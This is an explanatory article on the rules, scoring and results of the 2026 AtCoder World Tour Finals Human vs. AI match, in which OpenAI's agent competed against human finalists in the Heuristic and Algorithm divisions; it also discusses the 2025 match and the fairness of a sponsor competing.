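# Rules of the Human vs. AI Match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026

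## The World Tour Finals and their two divisions

The AtCoder World Tour Finals is a yearly invitational championship in competitive programming, a sport in which people write programs to solve set problems against the clock. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests on its website, holds the finals on site in Tokyo. The finals have two divisions. In the Algorithm division, contestants solve several problems exactly, and each answer is either right or wrong. In the Heuristic division, everyone works on a single optimization problem whose optimum they can't expect to find, and the best score wins.

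In July 2026 each final included an exhibition match called "Human vs. AI". The two contests' web pages, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* and *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, carry the same announcement that an AI agent from OpenAI, which also sponsored the event, would compete against the human finalists. An agent here means a language model together with the software that runs it. OpenAI's agent finished first in the Heuristic division and then in the Algorithm division.

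According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, narrowly beat an OpenAI model to win the 2025 Heuristic final. The model had led for most of the ten hours. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the Algorithm division.

### How the judge works

AtCoder contestants submit source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it. The menu guide in AtCoder's *第三回マスターズ選手権 -決勝-*, the page for the final of a team championship, describes the submit button as the way to submit source code. AtCoder's server compiles the code, translating it into a form the machine can run, then runs it on a series of inputs that contestants cannot see and checks the output for each one. Other contests work in much the same way. Under Ateneo ICPC's *Contest Rules*,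 for example, judges compile each program and test it on data they prepared in advance.

The hidden inputs matter because a problem statement usually comes with a few small samples, and a program can handle all of them and still be wrong. It may fail on an empty list, a very long one, or an arrangement its writer never thought of.

Each run must also stay within a time limit and a memory limit. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists these as 2 seconds and 1,024 MiB, about a gigabyte, for the 2025 Heuristic final. Contestants had ten hours to write their program, which then had two seconds to process each input. Someone with many computers can use them to develop a better program, but that program still runs on AtCoder's server with the same two-second limit as everyone else's.

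### Exact answers and better answers

A toy problem in the Algorithm style might give a list of whole numbers and ask how many pairs add up to 10. For the list 2, 8, 5, 5, 1, the answer is 2, because 2 and 8 form one pair and the two 5s form another. A program that prints 3 gets no credit for being close.

Trying every pair works on a short list, but with 200,000 numbers it takes about 20 billion checks, which is too many for a time limit of a couple of seconds. A better program reads the list once and keeps a count of each number it has read. For each new number, it looks up how many earlier ones would bring the sum to 10. This gives the same answer with only 200,000 lookups. In most Algorithm problems, a slow method is obvious, and the contestant has to find the idea that makes a fast one possible.

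The idea needed to solve a problem is very hard to find in the finals. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Dębiak described AtCoder's on-site Algorithm problems as extremely heavy on thinking but relatively easy to code afterward. The final had five problems and lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* profiles the contestants with short interviews. Kevin090228, who was fourth in the qualifying table, hoped to solve at least one problem, and peti1234 hoped for a score above zero.

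A Heuristic problem scores each valid answer by its quality instead of marking it solved or unsolved. For example, a van might leave a depot, make deliveries 1, 2 and 3 kilometres along a straight road, and drive back. Visiting the stops in order takes 6 kilometres, while visiting the second, then the first, then the third takes 8. Both routes are valid and earn a score, but the 6-kilometre route earns the better one.

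Three stops can be visited in only six sequences, so a program can try them all. Contest problems are far too big for that. One from November 2021, an example in Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, asked contestants to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and make the route through them as short as possible. Sakana AI, a company that built a test for AI systems from AtCoder's old heuristic problems, puts the number of combinations at roughly 10 to the power of 200, too many for any computer to try. The goal is therefore a better solution to a problem whose optimum is hard to find, as atcoder_official wrote in *HACK TO THE FUTURE 2026 (AtCoder Heuristic Contest 056) Announcement* (2025).

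A common method is simulated annealing. The program starts with any valid route and makes a small random change, such as swapping two stops. It keeps the change if the route gets shorter. Now and then it keeps a change that makes the route longer, because otherwise it can get stuck on a mediocre route that no single swap improves. It does this less and less often as its time runs out. Contestants who use this method can still get very different scores, because the result depends heavily on which changes the program tries and how quickly it can calculate the effect of each.

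In the Algorithm division, a solved problem needs no more work, and a contestant who has solved all five could only have done better by being faster. Contestants in the Heuristic division always have a reason to keep revising, so working quickly matters a great deal. Sakana AI estimated that in a four-hour contest a person might revise the code a dozen times at most, while an AI system of the time might revise it about 100 times. Its ALE-Agent, which generated hundreds or even thousands of candidate solutions, placed 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live AtCoder contest in May 2025.

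Sakana AI also found that ALE-Agent did well in four-hour contests and struggled in two-week ones, which suggests that a longer heuristic contest would suit humans better. This is weak evidence for how a two-day final would affect the human side, however, because the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model more than a year old by the time of the 2026 finals. Some of the agent's trouble also came from weaknesses that newer models tend not to have, such as failing to fix its own bugs.

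### Qualification and the finalists

AtCoder planned to invite 24 people to Tokyo, 12 in each division, based on their results in its contests during 2025, and promised to pay for their flights and hotels. Finalists had to compete on site. If one could not come, the place went to the next person in the rankings.

The table used GP30 points, which AtCoder gave to the top 30 in each qualifying contest. First place earned 100 points, second 75, third 60, fourth 50, tenth 26 and thirtieth 1.

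The qualifiers for the Algorithm division were the AtCoder Grand Contests, which all counted in full. The qualifiers for the Heuristic division were the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, where AtCoder multiplied the points by 1 for a long contest and by 0.5 for a short one. Someone who came second in a long contest (75 points) and first in a short one (100 points) would have 75 + 100 × 0.5 = 125 points. One of the long contests, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 056, which atcoder_official named as a qualifier, ran for ten days in November 2025, according to the dates in AtCoder (2025).

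Tied contestants shared the points for the places they occupied, so three people tied for first each got (100 + 75 + 60) / 3 points, a little over 78. People who helped set a contest could not enter it, so AtCoder scaled up their totals to compensate. If the year's contests had a total weight of X, and a person helped set contests with a weight of Y and scored S points in the others, their adjusted total was S / (X − Y) × X. For example, if X was 10, Y was 2 and S was 200, the adjusted total was 250. Testers of the Grand Contests did not get this adjustment.

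AtCoder also gives its regular contestants separate ratings for algorithm and heuristic contests. Each rating is a number that rises and falls with the contestant's results. The table shows the four highest-rated finalists in each division, with figures from AtCoder for the Algorithm division and from AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* for the Heuristic division.

| Division | Finalist | Country | Rating | GP30 points |
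|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | tourist | Belarus | 3797 | 277.0 |
| Algorithm | ksun48 | Canada | 3670 | 266.0 |
| Algorithm | ecnerwala | United States | 3619 | 173.0 |
| Algorithm | jiangly | China | 3607 | 129.0 |
| Heuristic | nikaj | Georgia | 3332 | 343.5 |
| Heuristic | saharan | Japan | 3318 | 365.0 |
| Heuristic | eijirou | Japan | 3281 | 374.5 |
| Heuristic | yosupo | Japan | 3224 | 286.5 |

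The two ratings are separate, so the gap between tourist's and nikaj's does not show which of them is the stronger programmer. The handle tourist belongs to Gennady Korotkevich, whom several other finalists named as a competitor they respect. The lowest rating was 3019 among the Algorithm finalists and 2904 among the Heuristic finalists. Five of the 12 Algorithm finalists came from China and two from Japan. All the Heuristic finalists except nikaj were Japanese.

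A single year's points do not always match the ratings. Kevin090228 had the lowest rating in the Algorithm field but the fourth-highest GP30 total, while jiangly, rated almost 600 points higher, qualified in seventh place. The people ranked 13th and 14th in the GP30 table were Algorithm finalists in place of those ranked 5th and 12th. The Heuristic finalists ranked from 2nd to 13th, so the person with the best heuristic results of 2025 was not among them. AtCoder's rule about runners-up would account for these replacements, though the profiles give no reasons.

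Dębiak, the one human who had beaten OpenAI's model in the 2025 final, was not a finalist in 2026 either. The field still included strong contestants. In the Heuristic division, terry_u16 listed a runner-up finish in 2025 and montplusa listed a fifth place. In the Algorithm division, ecnerwala had won at the 2024 finals. However, the agent's opponents were the best performers of one season who could travel to Tokyo, a slightly different group from the best in the world.

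AtCoder asked the finalists about their aspirations, and some of them had the match in mind. The finalist nikaj answered "Not letting AI win", and ksun48, second in the Algorithm table, answered "Lose gracefully to LLMs" (large language models).

### The schedule

The Heuristic final came first and took two days. Understanding AI reported that it ended on a Wednesday night and that the Algorithm final followed the next day. Since the finals were in the second week of July 2026, the Heuristic division would have run on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 July, and the Algorithm division on Thursday 9 July. These dates are inferred from the reported weekdays, not taken from an official timetable.

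AtCoder's rules for the Heuristic final give no hours except those of the overnight break, from 22:00 on the first day to 08:00 on the second, when the judge accepted no submissions. The format was much longer than in 2025, when AtCoder held the final on a single day, 16 July, from 09:00 to 19:00 Tokyo time.

The Algorithm final lasted 420 minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*. This parallel contest used the same point values as the final and let people outside it try the problems. It did not affect ratings, and AtCoder hid the standings until it ended. The problem writer was maroonrk.

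## OpenAI as sponsor and entrant

OpenAI sponsored the 2026 finals and entered both divisions. On the contest pages, AtCoder announced a special prize, the Humanity Prevails Award, for a participant who defeated OpenAI's agent and finished first.

AtCoder did not state the sponsorship's size or terms there, or whether OpenAI had a say in the rules, the length of the finals or the problems. That isn't evidence that OpenAI influenced them, but outsiders can judge the arrangement only by what is public.

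It is also unclear what the sponsorship paid for. When AtCoder promised to pay for the finalists' travel, it did not mention OpenAI or an AI match. First prize rose from 500,000 yen in 2025 to 1,000,000 yen in 2026, but AtCoder did not link the increase to the sponsor.

OpenAI was also both sponsor and entrant in 2025. On that year's Heuristic page, AtCoder published a message from OpenAI saying it was delighted to sponsor the finals and wishing all participants luck. The same message appeared on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* page, although OpenAI had no entrant in that division.

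On 15 July 2025, the day before the match, atcoder_official announced in *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (2025) that OpenAI would be a sponsor and that its AI would face top human programmers in an exhibition match called "Humans vs AI". AtCoder (2025) described the entrant only as a cutting-edge AI. A commenter asked whether it would be a publicly available model, such as o3-pro, or a stronger internal one. OpenAI did not reveal which model it had used, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

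### The 2025 match

The 2025 match took place in the Heuristic division only. AtCoder titled the problem "Group Commands and Wall Planning". *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026) describes the task as sending robots on a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. Before the robots set off, contestants could sort them into groups and add walls to the grid. One command could move a single robot or a whole group.

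Suppose two robots must each move three squares to the right. This takes six commands if they move separately and three if they move as a group. If one robot only needs to move one square, they can still move as a group if a wall stops that robot after its first step while the other continues. It is hard to find groups and walls that work for many robots at once, because a wall that helps one robot can block another.

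Przemysław Dębiak, the eventual winner, had once worked for OpenAI, where he helped develop and train OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. He had also won the marathon event of the TopCoder Open, another big programming championship, in 2008.

According to 홍, Dębiak thought that a program that designed the groups, routes and walls together would be too complicated to write in ten hours. He put the robots into one group, sent it along a fixed route, and looked for better results by changing only the walls. At the end, his program moved, one by one, any robots that had missed their destinations. He later explained that he prefers simple solutions because he can test and change them quickly and loses less time if the idea turns out to be wrong.

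OpenAI's entrant competed as OpenAIAHC. PC Gamer's *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)' says former OpenAI employee* (2025) described it as a custom reasoning model similar to o3, an OpenAI model of the time. The Decoder reported that it ran for all ten hours without human help and under the same rules as the finalists, and heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) added that AtCoder supplied identical hardware to everyone. The model started strongly, briefly lost the lead, caught up, and then fell behind Dębiak near the end. Tom's Hardware's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025) quoted Dębiak as saying that being close to the model's score had pushed him to give everything. The model's presence may therefore have improved the human result it was being compared with.

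Dębiak's lead was 5.5% on the provisional scores, which AtCoder calculates from a limited set of inputs during the contest. It grew to 9.5% in the official results, as Galka Reczko (2025), in *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)'*, also reported. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI's model. The margin is the difference between the two, divided by the model's score:

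(1,812,272,558,909 − 1,654,675,725,406) / 1,654,675,725,406 = 157,596,833,503 / 1,654,675,725,406 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

Dębiak scored 9.5% more than the model, which means the model scored 8.7% less than he did, because the second percentage is calculated from his higher score. PC Gamer printed one digit of Dębiak's score differently, but the 30,000-point discrepancy is far too small to affect either percentage. The margin compares points, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Dębiak's robots needed 9.5% fewer commands.

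Yoichi Iwata, the contest administrator, praised Dębiak's distinctive method. He thought the AI was excellent at raw optimization but "fell short of human creativity", according to Tom's Hardware. This fits Dębiak's own account, in which the crucial decision was what to leave out of the problem. But Iwata's comparison is with the best human contestant, and the model outscored all the others. Heise online counted ten contestants besides Dębiak, which matches the 11 participants reported by the University of Warsaw (2025), where he had studied. Tom's Hardware put the number of invited humans at 12.

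According to 홍, Dębiak cautioned that a single contest could not settle whether humans have a lasting advantage, and he considered the AI's ability to try many changes at once a strength. He also said it was easy to imagine a different problem on which the AI would finish far ahead of humans.

OpenAI's second-highest score did not lower any human's official rank. AtCoder published separate standings for the final and the exhibition, and gave detailed results with and without OpenAI. The finalist terry_u16 could therefore list a runner-up finish in the profile AtCoder published a year later, even though OpenAI's model had scored between terry_u16 and Dębiak.

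### What changed in 2026

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions OpenAI entered | Heuristic | Heuristic and Algorithm |
| Length of the Heuristic final | 10 hours | Two days, with an overnight break in submissions |
| Length of the Algorithm final | 300 minutes | 420 minutes |
| Named award for beating the AI | None listed | Humanity Prevails Award |

The biggest change was OpenAI's entry in the Algorithm division. The only explanation on record for its absence from that division in 2025 comes from a reporter at Understanding AI, who wrote that OpenAI's models weren't good enough but did not quote OpenAI or AtCoder on this.

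The explanation is plausible, however. The Decoder reported that Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the 2026 Algorithm final that the company could not have solved most of the final's problems six months earlier. But OpenAI's systems did very well in other contests with exact answers in 2025. One solved all 12 problems of the ICPC World Finals, a championship for university teams. Another would have ranked sixth among the 330 human participants in the International Olympiad in Informatics, which is for school students. If the explanation is correct, the models must have been too weak for AtCoder's thinking-heavy problems in particular.

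### Should a sponsor compete?

During the 2025 match, a commenter on an online forum described OpenAI's sponsorship as "a little suspicious", and another suggested that the company probably wanted the data. Neither spelled out an argument, but an obvious one is that an organizer has a reason to keep its sponsor happy. If the sponsor also competes, the organizer could favour it in the judging, show it the problems early, or choose a type of contest that suits it.

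OpenAI has a good deal to gain from the match. After the 2025 match, an OpenAI spokesperson called the result the first top-three placement by an AI model in a premier coding or math contest that the company knew of. The spokesperson also said that events like AtCoder's let OpenAI test how well its models plan over a long period and improve through trial and error, according to GovTech. The guess about data was therefore partly right, since OpenAI openly wanted to learn about its own model. It would not have needed to sponsor the match to study the humans' programs, because AtCoder has a page for all the submissions to the final.

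Favouritism in the judging is the easiest part of the objection to answer, because scoring is automatic and no human panel can favour a sponsor. AtCoder could still have altered the results, but it published the standings, and contestants who tested the submitted programs themselves might well have noticed a score that didn't match their own results.

AtCoder also had its own people write the problems. It credited wata_admin with the 2025 Heuristic problem and maroonrk with the Algorithm problems in both 2025 and 2026, according to its page for the 2026 open contest. AtCoder (2025) also named maspy, HIR180 and hirayuu_cf as testers for the 2025 Algorithm final. The official page for the 2026 Heuristic final lists no writer, but Understanding AI reported that the organizers chose that problem to help humans succeed, which would not favour OpenAI.

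Knowing who wrote a problem doesn't establish who saw it before the contest, and AtCoder's contest pages don't describe how it kept the problems from its sponsor. The best evidence therefore comes from the matches. OpenAI's model lost in 2025. According to The Decoder, its agent in the 2026 Algorithm final had failed at two of the five problems after two hours and several attempts, and solved the first of those two only after about three hours. An entrant that had received the problems in advance would hardly have struggled like this, so a leak seems unlikely. The evidence is weaker for the 2026 Heuristic final, which OpenAI won easily.

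A contest's format can favor one side even if the judge is fair and the problem writer is independent. In the same 2025 forum discussion, a commenter passed on the opinion of a friend who had been a successful competitive programmer. The friend thought that heuristic contests reward quick prototyping and repeated revision more than other programming contests do, which would have suited the AI of the time. On this view, holding the first match in the Heuristic division helped OpenAI, whatever the problem was.

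It is harder to tell whom the longer 2026 format helped. Dębiak said he was completely exhausted after the 2025 final, having slept about ten hours in three days. A second day with a night in between gives people a chance to rest, but it also gives an agent more time to compute. AtCoder has not explained on its contest pages who proposed the change or why, or whether OpenAI had to agree to it. A short public statement on these points would resolve much of the remaining objection.

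AtCoder published detailed qualification rules for the human finalists but none for AI systems. OpenAI was the only AI entrant that AtCoder announced, although at least one other company had a strong system. Sakana AI reported that its ALE-Agent won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest held after the 2025 match, finishing ahead of 804 people and using $1,300 of computing. Perhaps no other company asked to take part, or AtCoder wanted to keep the exhibition simple. But when the sponsor is also the only AI entrant, it gets all the publicity from an AI win, and its system can't be compared with a rival's.

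OpenAI may also have been able to choose its division. If Understanding AI is right about why the company stayed out of the 2025 Algorithm final, OpenAI's record of one second place and two firsts leaves out the contest it would most likely have lost, which makes the record a less reliable measure of year-to-year progress. This matters much less for the 2026 results, because OpenAI entered both divisions and AtCoder had announced this on the contest pages, so a defeat in either would have been as public as a win.

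## How the Algorithm division was scored

In the Algorithm final, the agent and the 12 finalists had 420 minutes to solve five problems, labelled A to E. Each problem was worth a fixed number of points, with no partial credit. The table shows the point values AtCoder listed for the 2026 and 2025 finals.

| Problem | Points in 2025 | Points in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 900 |
| B | 1,000 | 900 |
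| C | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| D | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| E | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 6,600 | 8,300 |

D and E made up 60% of the points in 2026, up from 52% the year before, which made a hard problem worth the risk. Solving only D (2,500 points) beat solving both A and C (2,400), and solving A and D (3,400) beat solving A, B and C (3,300). A finalist who had solved A and B therefore risked spending the rest of the contest on the wrong problem when choosing between C, which AtCoder presumably considered easier, and D, which was worth 1,000 points more.

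You can also work out which problems a contestant solved from the total score, except that A and B are worth the same, as are D and E. A score of 3,400, for example, can only come from one 900-point problem and one 2,500-point problem.

### Verdicts during the contest

AtCoder judged programs during the contest, a format it calls "full-feedback", so contestants learned whether a program had passed while they still had time to fix it. Some contests run their decisive tests only after time is up. In the profile AtCoder published, the finalist turmax recalled failing such tests on the easiest problem in their first contest on Codeforces, another programming website, because all the sample inputs had been squares.

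A failed attempt also gives the contestant a clue, although the input that caused the failure stays hidden. AtCoder's general rules mention verdicts such as wrong answer, exceeded time limit, and compile error. A wrong answer suggests a bug or a false assumption, while a contestant whose program is too slow may have the right idea and need a faster version of it.

Under its general rules, AtCoder normally accepts a correct answer even if the output contains extra spaces or line breaks.

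### The penalty

AtCoder ranked contestants by points first. If two had the same number of points, the one with the lower penalty finished higher. The formula was:

penalty = time taken to reach the current score + 5 minutes × number of incorrect attempts

The time in this formula runs from the start of the contest to the contestant's last correct solution. Someone who solves A after 40 minutes, B after 90 and D after 380 has a time of 380 minutes, and would have the same time if they had solved A at minute 300 and B at minute 350. Solving the easier problems early leaves more time for the others, but it doesn't lower the penalty by itself.

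On the final's page, AtCoder did not specify whether "incorrect attempts" included attempts on problems that the contestant never solved. The general rules, in the version that AtCoder posted for another 2026 contest, answer this with two examples:

- A contestant solves A, gets B wrong once, and then solves B at 11 minutes 3 seconds. The wrong attempt adds five minutes, for a penalty of 16:03.
- A contestant solves A and B, fails at C three times, gives up on it, and solves D at 88 minutes 22 seconds. The penalty is 88:22, because the contestant never solved C and the three failures do not count.

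Compile errors don't count either. These rules very probably applied to the final too, because the final used AtCoder's usual formula. AtCoder printed the same wording for AtCoder Grand Contest 005, an ordinary contest in the series that later served as the division's qualifiers.

To illustrate the penalty, suppose two contestants have both solved A, B and D, for 4,300 points. One finishes the three problems at minute 380, after five wrong attempts on them. The other finishes at minute 400 with no wrong attempts.

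| Contestant | Last correct solution | Wrong attempts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Minute 380 | 5 | 380 + 5 × 5 = 405 |
| More careful | Minute 400 | 0 | 400 + 0 × 5 = 400 |

The careful contestant wins despite finishing 20 minutes later. If two of the faster contestant's five mistakes had been on C, which neither contestant solved, only three would count, and the faster contestant would win with a penalty of 395.

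A five-minute penalty is still small in a seven-hour contest. Suppose a contestant is 80% sure that a program is correct, and that ten minutes of checking would expose any mistake. Checking before submitting always takes ten minutes. Submitting at once adds no time if the program is correct and 15 minutes if it isn't, five for the penalty and ten for the checking. The average is 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes, so it is usually better to submit without checking first.

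### What wrong attempts cost an agent

Because points outrank penalty, solving another problem always improves a contestant's score, however many attempts it takes. For example, an agent that solves A to D, then fails at E 60 times before solving it at minute 419, has a penalty of 419 + 60 × 5 = 719 minutes. It still has 8,300 points and finishes ahead of anyone with 5,800, even someone who reached that score in the first hour without a mistake. If the agent never solves E, the 60 failures add no penalty.

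The human finalists competed under the same formula, but the small penalty for wrong submissions probably helps an agent more. A person whose idea fails after two hours may need a long time to find another. An agent can develop several candidate programs, submit the most promising, and use the verdict to decide what to do next. The penalty would discourage it from submitting only if a human was likely to reach the same number of points.

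An entrant still has to solve the problem, because a random variation on a wrong idea has almost no chance of passing every test. Extra attempts are most useful to an entrant that is already close, such as one with a correct method and a small bug, or one with two plausible methods and no quick way to choose between them.

### The result

The agent solved all five problems and scored the maximum of 8,300 points. According to The Decoder, the runner-up was tour1st, a finalist from China, with 4,300 points. tour1st had tied for eighth in the qualifying table and is a different competitor from tourist, who topped it.

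tour1st's 4,300 points can only have come from two 900-point problems and one 2,500-point problem. No human solved C or E, so tour1st must have solved A, B and D.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's agent | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved quickly | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved quickly | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved by tour1st, perhaps by others |
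| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Not solved |

Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said on the division's livestream that in tests on past contests the agent had typically solved everything in under an hour, and that A, B and C had gone similarly. Solving those three problems gave the agent 3,300 points. After two hours it was still stuck on D and E, but no human had solved more than one problem, so the best human score was at most 2,500.

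The agent solved D after about three hours, which took it to 5,800 points. It solved E shortly after Minaiev left the livestream, though The Decoder does not give the time. Its penalty was therefore between three and seven hours, plus five minutes for each wrong attempt. The exact penalty did not affect the ranking, because nobody else matched its 8,300 points.

Problem D decided the match. Without D and E, the agent would have finished on 3,300 points, 1,000 behind tour1st, and a human would have met the conditions for the Humanity Prevails Award. Solving D put the agent 1,500 points above the highest score any human would reach, and solving E widened that margin. For about three hours, though, the agent had fewer points than tour1st would finish with, so the match was closer than the final score makes it look.

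The rule on wrong attempts may have mattered because the agent's early submissions to D and E failed. If AtCoder had allowed only one submission per problem, and the agent's submissions to D and E had both been wrong, it would have stayed on 3,300 points. tour1st would then have won, provided that tour1st's own first submissions were all correct. But under such a rule everyone would have checked their programs more thoroughly, including the agent, which might have held back its early attempts and solved D anyway. A longer penalty, even an hour per wrong attempt, would have made no difference, because 8,300 points would still have beaten 4,300.

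The penalty mattered more among the humans. Between them they solved only A, B and D, so each finalist's score had to be 0, 900, 1,800, 2,500, 3,400 or 4,300. With 12 finalists and six possible scores, at least two must have tied on points. If they scored above zero, the time of their last solution and their number of mistakes would have decided who ranked higher.

If all 12 finalists had pooled their correct programs, they would still have had only A, B and D, for 4,300 points, the same as tour1st alone. They might have done better by working together from the start, since they could have divided up the problems and shared ideas, and some of them may have had half a solution to C. AtCoder's general rules require people to compete alone unless a contest specifies otherwise.

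### Five to three, or 93% more points

The Decoder summed up the result as a win by "5 to 3", counting the problems that the agent and tour1st solved. The points give a more dramatic picture:

(8,300 − 4,300) / 4,300 = 4,000 / 4,300 ≈ 0.93, or 93% more points

The agent solved only 67% more problems than tour1st. Its lead in points was larger because its two extra problems, C and E, were worth an average of 2,000 points each, compared with 1,433 for the three that tour1st solved.

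The points are better for ranking contestants, since they give some credit for taking on a harder problem. But the 93% margin depends on values that AtCoder chose. If AtCoder had made E worth 5,000 points, the agent would have won by 10,800 to 4,300, a margin of 151%, with the same programs.

Neither figure measures how much harder C and E were than the other problems. A contestant one bug away from solving E got zero points for it, the same as someone who had no idea where to start. The agent could not score more than 8,300, so its points would have been the same whether it had solved E at minute 200 or at minute 419.

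The point values also don't closely match how the humans did. AtCoder valued D and E equally, but tour1st solved D and no human solved E. C was worth 1,000 points less than D, and no human solved it either. C may have been harder for people than AtCoder expected, or they may have spent their time on D because it was worth more. The number of people who solved C in the open contest, and how long they took, would help show which explanation is right.

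### How hard were D and E?

Dębiak, the 2025 Heuristic winner, followed the match on X and considered problems D and E unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards. Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion, said they were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He had expected the system to solve every problem and was surprised that it struggled.

Minaiev had a reason to emphasize the difficulty, since it excused the agent's slow progress and would make any later success more impressive. Dębiak had no such stake in 2026, although he used to work for OpenAI. The point values, which AtCoder set without knowing how the agent would do, also provide some support for both of them. D and E were worth 2,500 points each, while the most valuable problem in the 2025 final was worth 2,000. AtCoder also allowed two more hours than in 2025. Points don't measure difficulty exactly from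 one year to the next, but it seems safe to conclude that D and E were very hard in general, not just for this agent.

Even so, the problems that were hard for the humans were not always hard for the agent. The agent apparently had no more trouble with C than with A and B, yet none of the 12 finalists solved C. Understanding AI also reported that two of the five problems were not solved by any finalist. The comparison is much closer on D. The agent needed about three hours, and tour1st solved the problem within seven, but The Decoder does not report exactly when, so tour1st may have solved it first.

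Problem E is the clearest case of the agent doing something the humans could not do in the time available. It is also the best example of a change Dębiak noticed during the match. He thought AI had moved past the stage where it either found a correct solution quickly or was completely helpless. The agent failed on E for at least three hours before solving it. A system that can keep making progress for that long benefits more from a seven-hour contest than one that succeeds or fails in the first hour.

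## How the Heuristic division was scored

In the Heuristic final, contestants could keep replacing their programs with better ones for two days. AtCoder then ranked the contestants by how well their last programs did on a new set of inputs.

The Heuristic division had only one problem, so contestants did not have to choose between problems, as the Algorithm finalists did with C and D. But the result depended heavily on which problem the organizers picked. Sakana AI entered the same agent in two consecutive AtCoder heuristic contests in 2025, and it finished 154th (top 16%) in the first and 21st (top 2%) in the second. AtCoder selected the human finalists on a year of contests, which evens out that kind of luck.

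Contestants could use any programming language available on AtCoder. The choice matters because a heuristic program usually searches until its time runs out, so a language that runs the search five times as fast lets the program try five times as many routes. Since everyone was limited to AtCoder's languages, nobody could gain speed from a custom compiler.

AtCoder also made the final an individual competition and prohibited contestants from publishing their solutions before it ended. The publishing ban matters more in a two-day contest because good ideas could otherwise spread overnight.

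### The five-minute wait

Contestants could resubmit without penalty but had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which allowed about 120 submissions in ten hours. AtCoder used the same wait in the 2025 final, but set it at 30 minutes in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 066, a qualifier for the 2027 finals.

Without a wait between submissions, a contestant could submit many times and benefit from luck. Simulated annealing makes random changes, so the same program can score slightly differently each time it runs with new random numbers. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 12 tries will be about 1.6% better than the program's average, and the best of 120 about 2.6% better.

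A contestant could also use submissions to learn about the hidden inputs. For example, they could write a delivery program that takes a terrible route whenever the map has more than 500 stops. If the score dropped, they would know that the hidden inputs include such maps. Each submission reveals only a little, so a five-minute wait between submissions makes this slow.

In theory, the wait restricts an AI more than a person. Sakana AI's 2025 estimates for a four-hour contest work out to about three revisions an hour for a person and 25 for an AI. At those rates, a person would stay below the limit of 12 submissions an hour, while an AI would have to leave about half its revisions unsubmitted.

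The wait between submissions is a small handicap, because contestants can use AtCoder's tools to generate inputs and calculate scores on their own computers. An agent can therefore test 25 versions in an hour and submit only the best.

### Provisional scores and the system test

The standings during the contest were provisional. After the contest, AtCoder ran a system test on a larger set of inputs that included none of those used for the provisional standings, so working out the provisional inputs and storing a good answer for each would not have helped.

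The new inputs also guard against a more innocent mistake. Contestants use trial and error to adjust a simulated annealing program's settings, such as how often it accepts a worse route early on, and they can end up choosing settings that happen to suit the provisional inputs. Suppose version X scores 100 on each of three provisional inputs, while version Y scores 130, 90 and 95, for an average of 105. Version Y looks better only because of the first input. If inputs like that are rare, Y might average 93 in the system test while X stays at 100.

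A careful contestant would test both versions on hundreds of generated inputs and might well submit X, despite its lower provisional score. The provisional standings can therefore mislead spectators and sometimes contestants. In 2025, for example, Dębiak's lead grew in the system test.

If a rival's score suddenly jumps in the provisional standings, contestants can infer that there is a better approach than their own, although they can't see what it is.

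### Only the last submission counted

AtCoder ran the system test only on each contestant's last submission that did not get a compile error (CE). If that program crashed or ran too slowly, it still counted as the contestant's final entry, even if an earlier one had done better.

The five-minute wait between submissions made revising a program riskier near the end. Suppose a contestant submits a sound program 20 minutes before the finish and a revised version three minutes before it, and the provisional result shows that the new version is too slow on some inputs. The contest will end before the contestant can resubmit the old one. To leave time to undo a risky change, a contestant needed to submit it with more than five minutes left, plus the time it took to see the result.

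The possible gain from a late change is often too small to justify the risk. If a change would raise the score by 1% but might ruin the program, it raises the expected score only if the chance of ruin is below about 1%. Contestants also care about their rank, so a leader has good reason to stop early, while someone slightly behind may reasonably gamble. The finalist saharan's stated aim for 2026 was to try not to introduce bugs, which suited the rule well.

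AtCoder doesn't always rank contestants this way. In the final of its 2026 team championship, AtCoder used the highest scores during the contest, so a bad last submission didn't lower a team's result. For Contest 066, which had the same system-test rule as the World Tour Finals, AtCoder warned contestants to make sure their final submission was the right one.

The stricter rule is useful when one entrant can produce programs much faster than the others. If AtCoder had run the system test on every submission and kept the best result, a contestant with 120 submissions would have had 120 chances to score well by luck. Instead, each contestant had to choose one program before seeing its score on the new inputs.

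### The overnight break

Nobody could submit between 22:00 and 08:00, an overnight break as long as the entire 2025 final. Staying up therefore gave contestants no extra feedback from the judge, and they could not lose places in the standings while they slept.

The rule covers submissions only. AtCoder did not say in the published rules whether the finalists could keep working on their programs at night, or whether OpenAI had to pause its agent. Both points considerably affect how fair the break was.

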